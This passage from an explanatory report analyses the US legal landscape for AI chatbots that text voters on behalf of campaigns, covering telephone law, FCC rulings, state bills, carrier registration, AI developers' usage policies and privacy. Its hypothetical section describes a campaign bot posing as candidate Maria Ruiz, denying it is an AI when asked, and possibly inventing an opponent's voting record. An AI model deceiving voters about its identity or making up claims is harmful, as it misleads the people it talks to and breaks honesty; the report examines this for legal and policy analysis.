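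Such a test would show when the bot gives a wrong polling place, but not what it tells voters who ask their own questions. Researchers would need transcripts for that, with personal details removed. They would have to choose the sample themselves, since a vendor could leave out embarrassing conversations. They would also need the approved material and the bot's instructions for each date, to tell whether a false promise came from the LLM or from the campaign.

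The sample would have to be large. If researchers read 300 random conversations and find no false statements, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of conversations gives this upper limit, with 95 percent confidence. In a program with 21,316 conversations, about 213 voters could have received false information. Reading 3,000 conversations without finding an error would lower the limit to about 21 voters.

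Researchers can check voting information against official sources, as de la Fuente and colleagues did by compiling the correct answers before grading the models. Claims about candidates are harder to grade because no election office can rule on whether Ruiz's opponent "voted for higher taxes 12 times", and careful researchers could disagree about which votes to count.

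## The rules on AI texting

In 2026, no federal law required campaigns to tell voters that an AI was texting them. Deseret News reported in May that there was no federal regulation of AI transparency. The rules that apply come from telephone law, wireless carriers, states, election agencies and the companies that make the AI models, and most were written for other purposes.

### Federal telephone law

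The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA) is the main federal law on unwanted calls and texts, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) administers it. According to the FCC's *P2P Alliance Petition for Clarification* (2020), the law's central ban is on calling or texting a cell phone with an autodialer, or calling one with an artificial or prerecorded voice, without the recipient's prior consent, except in an emergency. A campaign that texts strangers from a voter file has no such consent, so it cannot use an autodialer.

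Peer-to-peer texting companies say their software isn't an autodialer because a person sends each text. In the 2020 ruling, an FCC bureau agreed in principle. According to *Two P2Ps in a Pod*, by the law firm Manatt, a platform isn't an autodialer if it can't send a text "without a person actively and affirmatively manually dialing each one", and sending a large volume of texts doesn't determine whether it is one. Manatt interpreted the ruling to mean that click-to-text platforms in general aren't autodialers. But JD Supra points out that the bureau had too little information to decide whether the petitioners' own platform was one.

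The ruling left some doubt about what counts as dialing by hand, because a volunteer on a texting platform clicks "send" but doesn't type phone numbers. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) and five other groups challenged the ruling in July 2020 (Mintz, 2020). NCLC's *Consumer Groups Application for Review P2P* argued that companies had created the platforms "just for the purpose of evading the TCPA's protections" and that the bureau had misjudged how automated the platforms were.

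That challenge was pending for almost six years before the FCC dismissed it in *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Dismisses Eleven Petitions* (2026). The FCC said that nobody had pursued the petitions for several years and nobody objected to dropping them, so it did not rule on the argument. Joe Shields raised the argument again the same month, asking the FCC to declare that a system is an autodialer if it uses a "perfunctory human being" only to click "send" on thousands of texts an hour. The FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026) invited responses to his petition until October 19, two weeks before the election.

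The click may matter less than this dispute suggests, because the Supreme Court narrowed the definition of an autodialer in 2021. Facebook had texted login alerts to Noah Duguid, who never had an account. Facebook argued that it sent targeted texts to numbers already in its database, SCOTUSblog reports. The court ruled for Facebook, holding that an autodialer must be able to store or produce phone numbers "using a random or sequential number generator", according to Justia's *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021).

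Campaigns also text numbers from a database, the voter file. Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Limits the TCPA's Definition of Autodialer* concludes that companies may not need consent to use automated systems with existing lists. An AI that replies without a person would fail the bureau's 2020 test, but software that fails the test still isn't an autodialer without the number generator, and an LLM doesn't need one to answer a voter who has just texted it. So replacing the volunteer with an AI probably doesn't bring a texting program under the consent rule.

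A decision in Shields's favor might not change this. The FCC would have to explain how a system without a number generator fits the Supreme Court's definition. Trial judges could also disagree with the FCC, since the Supreme Court held in 2025 that they don't have to follow the agency's interpretations of the TCPA.

### Why AI calls need consent and AI texts don't

AI voice calls face a stricter rule than AI-written texts. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters got a call in an imitation of Joe Biden's voice. The following month the FCC voted unanimously to confirm that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under the TCPA, according to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026). A campaign that wants to use an AI caller like Ashley on cell phones therefore needs each voter's prior consent, whatever dialing method it uses. The ruling doesn't cover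 texts, because a text has no voice. In 2023, in a case from California, a federal appeals court rejected the argument that texts have a voice under the TCPA.

Club for Growth, a conservative advocacy group, asked the FCC in August 2026 to drop the consent requirement for noncommercial political calls, including those with AI voices. It proposed a limit of three calls per caller in 30 days and an automated way to opt out. According to ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026), the group said AI calls would help it reach voters in more languages, while Commissioner Anna Gomez predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". In NCLC's *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, Rouzer (2026) warned of fake versions of recognizable voices. The request was still pending on October 20. If the FCC grants it, AI calls will be about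 as free of federal consent rules as AI texts already seem to be.

The FCC came closest to regulating AI texts in August 2024, when it proposed rules on disclosing AI. The Federal Register (2024) gives a definition of "AI-generated call" that included texts written by LLMs. But the proposal treated calls and texts differently:

- A caller using an AI voice would have had to say so at the beginning of each call.
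- A sender of AI-written texts would only have had to tell people, when asking for their consent, that it might cover AI-generated content. This applied only to autodialed texts.

The proposal would have required disclosure only when a campaign asked for consent, and campaigns that text from a voter file without an autodialer don't ask for it. The American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC) still objected. In October 2024, it told its members that the proposal would require disclaimers on AI-generated texts, which overstated the requirement.

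The FCC doesn't appear to have adopted the proposal. The report in Deseret News suggests this, as does a bill in Congress that would require disclosure in robocalls that use AI to emulate a person. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* lists the bill as pending, and the bill would be less necessary if the FCC already had such a rule.

### Opt-outs and the wireless carriers

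Federal protection for someone who replies "stop" has the same gap. Under FCC rules, people can withdraw consent to robocalls and robotexts by replying "stop". But the FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), a draft order from September, counts a text as a robocall only if an autodialer sent it. If AI texting doesn't use an autodialer, the FCC's opt-out rules probably don't apply to it.

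The FCC has also loosened those rules. The changes took effect on November 25, 2026, according to Gayed (2026) in *The FCC Rewrote Its Robocall Rules Before They Ever Took Effect*. Callers may now apply an opt-out from one category of informational message to that category alone, and may name a single method of opting out. Where the rules apply, a sender could therefore require the word "STOP", even though an LLM can recognize opt-out requests worded differently.

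In practice, carriers do more to make opt-outs work. Under the guidelines of CTIA, the wireless industry's trade group, senders should act on opt-outs written in normal language as well as on the standard keywords. Senders should also get consent before the first text, which campaigns don't do when they text people from a voter file.

Carriers have more control over who can send texts. Organizations that use software to text from ordinary ten-digit numbers, for marketing or political campaigns, have to register with an industry database called The Campaign Registry. They describe the purpose of their texts and supply sample messages. Political groups can prove their identity through Campaign Verify, a nonprofit. A carrier can block a sender that doesn't register, which is faster than a lawsuit.

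Registration identifies the sender to the carrier, but it doesn't show voters whether a person or an AI is writing the texts. Sample messages also suit broadcasts better than conversations, because a campaign can show a carrier its opening message in advance but not the thousands of different replies an LLM will write.

### What North Dakota, California and New Jersey require

The laws of North Dakota and California don't require campaigns to tell people in the first message if they are talking to a virtual assistant, though Javaid reported in July 2026 that they do. She also reported, correctly, that New Jersey might soon require disclosure.

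North Dakota's *House Bill No. 1167* (2025) requires political content that uses AI "to visually or audibly impersonate a human" to prominently carry the words "THIS CONTENT GENERATED BY ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE." The law exempts "content solely using artificial intelligence for text generation", and a text conversation is not visual or audible impersonation in the ordinary sense. A bot would need the label if it sent voters an AI-made picture or voice recording of the candidate, but not for ordinary replies. The law has been in force since August 1, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert.

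Another North Dakota law, which may be more relevant, makes it a misdemeanor to publish a political advertisement that is untrue, deceptive or misleading, either knowingly or "with reckless disregard for its truth". KVRR's *Gov. Armstrong signs 2 bills affecting North Dakota political communications, advertising* reports that House Bill 1204 extended this law to text messages. A campaign that didn't know its bot had invented a vote by the opponent would have a defense. The defense would be much weaker if staff had read the false answer in the transcripts and left the bot running. A court would first have to decide whether a reply to one voter is an advertisement.

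California has a law about bots and elections, which took effect in 2019. The text, in FindLaw's *California Code, Business and Professions Code*, forbids using a bot online with "the intent to mislead" a Californian about its "artificial identity", but only if the user's purpose is also to knowingly deceive that person about "the content of the communication" in order to sell something or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is safe from liability, but a campaign that doesn't disclose its bot hasn't necessarily broken the law.

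The law probably doesn't cover text messages. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025), "online" means appearing on a "public-facing Internet Web site, Web application, or digital application", including a social network. An ordinary text travels over the phone network to one person and doesn't appear anywhere public. The campaign seems to have the better argument even though a prosecutor could argue that a phone's messaging app is a digital application and that many messages now travel over the internet, because the app isn't public-facing the way a social network is.

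The definition of a bot is also hard to apply when people and AI send messages from the same account. Sampson and Van Eecke, in *California's Bolstering Online Transparency Act targets bot disclosures in elections and transactions*, quote it as an automated online account where "all or substantially all" of the actions or posts aren't the result of a person. Suppose volunteers trigger about 1.17 million opening messages, the number Wisconsin voters received, and an AI sends five replies in each of 21,316 conversations. The AI would have sent only 8 percent of the account's messages. A court that counted each of those conversations separately would find a much larger share, and the wording doesn't make clear which method is right.

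California's legislature considered a bill much closer to Javaid's description. As introduced, AB 410 would have required every bot to disclose that it was a bot before any interaction and to answer truthfully when asked. Committee amendments placed the disclosure duty on the person using the bot, as in the version in AGORA's *California AB 410* (2025). The Assembly passed the bill, but a Senate committee held it on August 29, 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025).

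New Jersey's bill, A4729, fits AI texting best. It would apply to chatbots that use generative AI to give voters information about an election or about a candidate's accomplishments, positions or qualifications. It explicitly covers text as well as audio and video, and requires a clear disclosure before the chatbot delivers the content, according to *Proposed New Jersey Legislation Signals Expanding AI Compliance Obligations* (2026). A bot that first asked which issue matters most to the voter could perhaps wait until its second message to disclose, because a question gives the voter no information. The bill reached the Assembly's Appropriations Committee in May 2026 but wasn't yet law at that point, according to LegiList's *A 4729* (2026).

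### Why deepfake laws don't reach text conversations

Far more states regulate political deepfakes. Deseret News counts 29 that either ban AI-generated images, videos or voices in politics or require disclosure. These laws target false evidence, such as a video in which a candidate seems to admit to a crime. Delaware's law, for example, covers altered images, audio and video distributed within 90 days of an election to deceive voters or harm a candidate, according to AAPC.

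If a bot texts "I support a freeze" as Maria Ruiz, the invented candidate, the conversation contains no altered picture or sound for a deepfake law to cover. These laws also mostly protect candidates from imitation by others, and Ruiz has authorized the bot. The bot might instead mislead the voter about who is writing, even if every statement about Ruiz's platform is true.

### Sponsor disclaimers and the Federal Election Commission

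Federal election law requires many campaign ads to state who paid for them. In 2002 the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, advised a company that political texts did not need this disclaimer, under an exception for small items such as buttons and pens. Texts were limited to 160 characters at the time. Phones now join longer messages together, so that reasoning is weaker now. The disclaimer also covers only who paid, so a campaign could include it in every text without mentioning AI.

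The FEC decided in September 2024 not to write rules on AI in campaigns, saying that the existing federal ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies whatever technology someone uses. That ban bars candidates and their agents from damaging an opponent by pretending to speak for the opponent's campaign, and it bars anyone from raising money by pretending to act for a candidate or party.

A bot that a federal candidate authorizes to speak in her own voice does neither. The ban would apply if her opponent ran a fake version of it to give voters offensive answers. If an outside group did so without asking for money or working for the opponent, the ban might not apply. The FEC has no authority over state races, including Ruiz's campaign for the legislature and the Wisconsin Supreme Court election, which fall under state election law.

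### What AI companies allow

LLM developers have their own rules, and some of these were stricter than any statute going into 2026. The main question for AI texting is whether a developer bans campaigning itself or only deception.

| Company | Policy | What it meant for AI texting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Usage policies of October 2025 | Listed political campaigning among prohibited uses, which on its face rules out a campaign's texting bot |
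| Anthropic | Policy in effect from September 2025 | Replaced a broad ban on campaign content with bans on deception and on targeting voters |
| Google | Generative AI policy of December 2024 | No general ban on campaigning, but a ban on deceptive impersonation and on passing off AI content as human to deceive |
| Meta | License terms for Llama 4, April 2025 | No general ban on campaigning, but a ban on presenting the model's output as human-written |

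OpenAI's policy made no distinction between bots that tried to persuade voters and bots that only answered questions, since both are campaigning. Anthropic's policy was less strict. It might have allowed a bot that answered every voter from the same documents, but one that chose its arguments based on a voter's record would have come close to prohibited targeting. Google's and Meta's terms didn't rule out persuasion by a bot that identified itself. These companies revise their terms often, so a vendor has to check the version in force when it sends the texts.

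OpenAI has enforced its policy against a campaign chatbot at least once. In January 2024 it suspended the developer of Dean.Bot, which a political action committee had commissioned to talk to voters online in the voice of Dean Phillips, a Democratic presidential candidate. OpenAI suspended the developer even though the bot told users that it was an AI.

Enforcement is harder with private texts. Since the vendors haven't named their models, a voter who objects doesn't know which AI company to complain to. A vendor can also run a downloadable model like Llama on its own computers, where the developer can't see the conversations. Even when a developer acts, it can only cut off access, and the campaign could move to another model within days.

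### Privacy of what voters write

A voter who tells a campaign's bot that she lost her job has little legal control over what happens to that information. The United States has no general federal privacy law, and state privacy laws mostly regulate businesses. California's law lets people have companies delete their personal data, but it covers only for-profit businesses above a certain size, which leaves out campaigns and most political committees. A vendor may qualify as a business, but when it handles data for a campaign, the campaign usually decides what to keep.

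California's law also gives extra protection to certain sensitive data, including religious beliefs and union membership, but not to political opinions. European law protects political opinions too, and organizations there need a specific legal ground to process them.

The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, could act against a vendor that broke its own privacy promises, but this protects voters only if the vendor made any. Otherwise, what happens to the data depends largely on the contract between the campaign and the vendor, which voters don't see. The contract could let the vendor keep the transcripts after the election or use them to improve its product for another client. Campaigns can also rent or sell their contact lists, and a list showing what worries each person is worth more than one with only names and phone numbers.

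### One bot in two states

Suppose Ruiz's campaign uses a bot that texts as the candidate and never mentions AI. It opens with "Hi, it's Maria Ruiz. Which local issue matters most to you?" Dana, a voter, asks whether this is really Maria, and the bot says yes. The table compares Dana's legal position in California with her position in a state that has no disclosure law for bots.

| Question | California | State without a disclosure law |
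| --- | --- | --- |
| Can the campaign text Dana without her consent? | Probably, if it texts numbers from a list | Same |
| Must the bot say it is an AI? | Probably not, unless a court applies the bot law to texts and finds deception | No |
| Can the bot claim to be Ruiz? | Risky if the bot law covers texts | No bot law prevents it |
| Could the AI company object? | Yes, under any of the four policies above | Same |
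| Can Dana make the campaign delete her texts? | Probably not | Probably not |

The bot told Dana it was a person when she asked, so the campaign could hardly argue that she misunderstood. California's prosecutors would still have to show that the campaign deliberately set up the bot to mislead people this way. An instruction to deny being an AI would show that intent. The case would be harder if the model produced the denial without such an instruction.

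Prosecutors would then have to prove that the campaign wanted to deceive Dana about the content of the texts. If the bot described Ruiz's tax plan accurately, the campaign could say that Dana was mistaken only about who wrote them. Prosecutors might answer that "I promise to fight for this" means something different when Ruiz hasn't written it. A false claim about her opponent would make their case easier, if the campaign knew it was false. The case would still fail if a court decided that texts aren't "online".

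In either state, Dana could complain to the carrier, the AI company or a reporter, and in California those complaints would probably get results sooner than a prosecution. The two states therefore differ much less than they would if California had passed AB 410.

### The free-speech objection

American courts give political speech the strongest constitutional protection, and a disclosure rule makes campaigns say something they might prefer not to. AAPC raised this objection to the FCC's proposal and asked for "more targeted rules to protect political free speech". It argued that disclaimers could turn voters off before they heard the message, even a reminder to vote, and that small campaigns might struggle with the cost. The Supreme Court has also protected anonymous political speech, striking down an Ohio ban on unsigned campaign leaflets in 1995.

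The AI penalty strengthens the objection, since the required words could make the rest of the message less welcome. But "paid for by" lines may have the same effect when they reveal a sponsor that voters dislike. In *Citizens United* (2010), the decision that freed corporations to spend on elections, the Supreme Court upheld disclaimers on political ads because they inform voters without preventing anyone from speaking. A bot disclosure would also reveal less than a sponsor disclaimer does, because it would tell Dana that software is writing without naming the person or group behind it.

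EPIC, a privacy organization, supported the FCC's proposal in its *APA Comments*, arguing that people should know when they are interacting with AI. This argument is strongest for conversations, where Dana decides how much to reveal and how far to trust a promise partly by judging who is writing. She doesn't have to do this when she reads a leaflet.

The length of a required disclosure matters too. In 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California deepfake law, partly because the label it required would have filled the screen of the video at issue. A text can identify a bot much more briefly. "I'm an AI assistant for Maria Ruiz" is only eight characters longer than "I'm texting for Maria Ruiz".

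A law that requires this short introduction when an AI conducts the conversation would probably have a good chance in court. A law that required a label on every text an LLM helped draft would be harder to defend, because it would burden far more speech and give voters less information. A rule making bots announce their persuasive aims would also be harder to defend, because the state would be telling a campaign how to describe its own motives.

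### Federal efforts to override state AI laws

States may have less freedom to write such rules if Congress or the Trump administration succeeds in overriding their AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a long-term ban on enforcing state AI laws. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also told the FCC to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.

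An executive order can't repeal a state law. To block one, the Justice Department has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution, and the FCC can override states only if Congress has given it the power. It is doubtful that the FCC has that power here, because its authority comes from communications law, and a standard for what developers disclose about their models would differ from a rule on what a campaign's bot tells voters. Unless Congress or a court intervenes, New Jersey can still pass A4729, and California can try again with a bill like AB 410.
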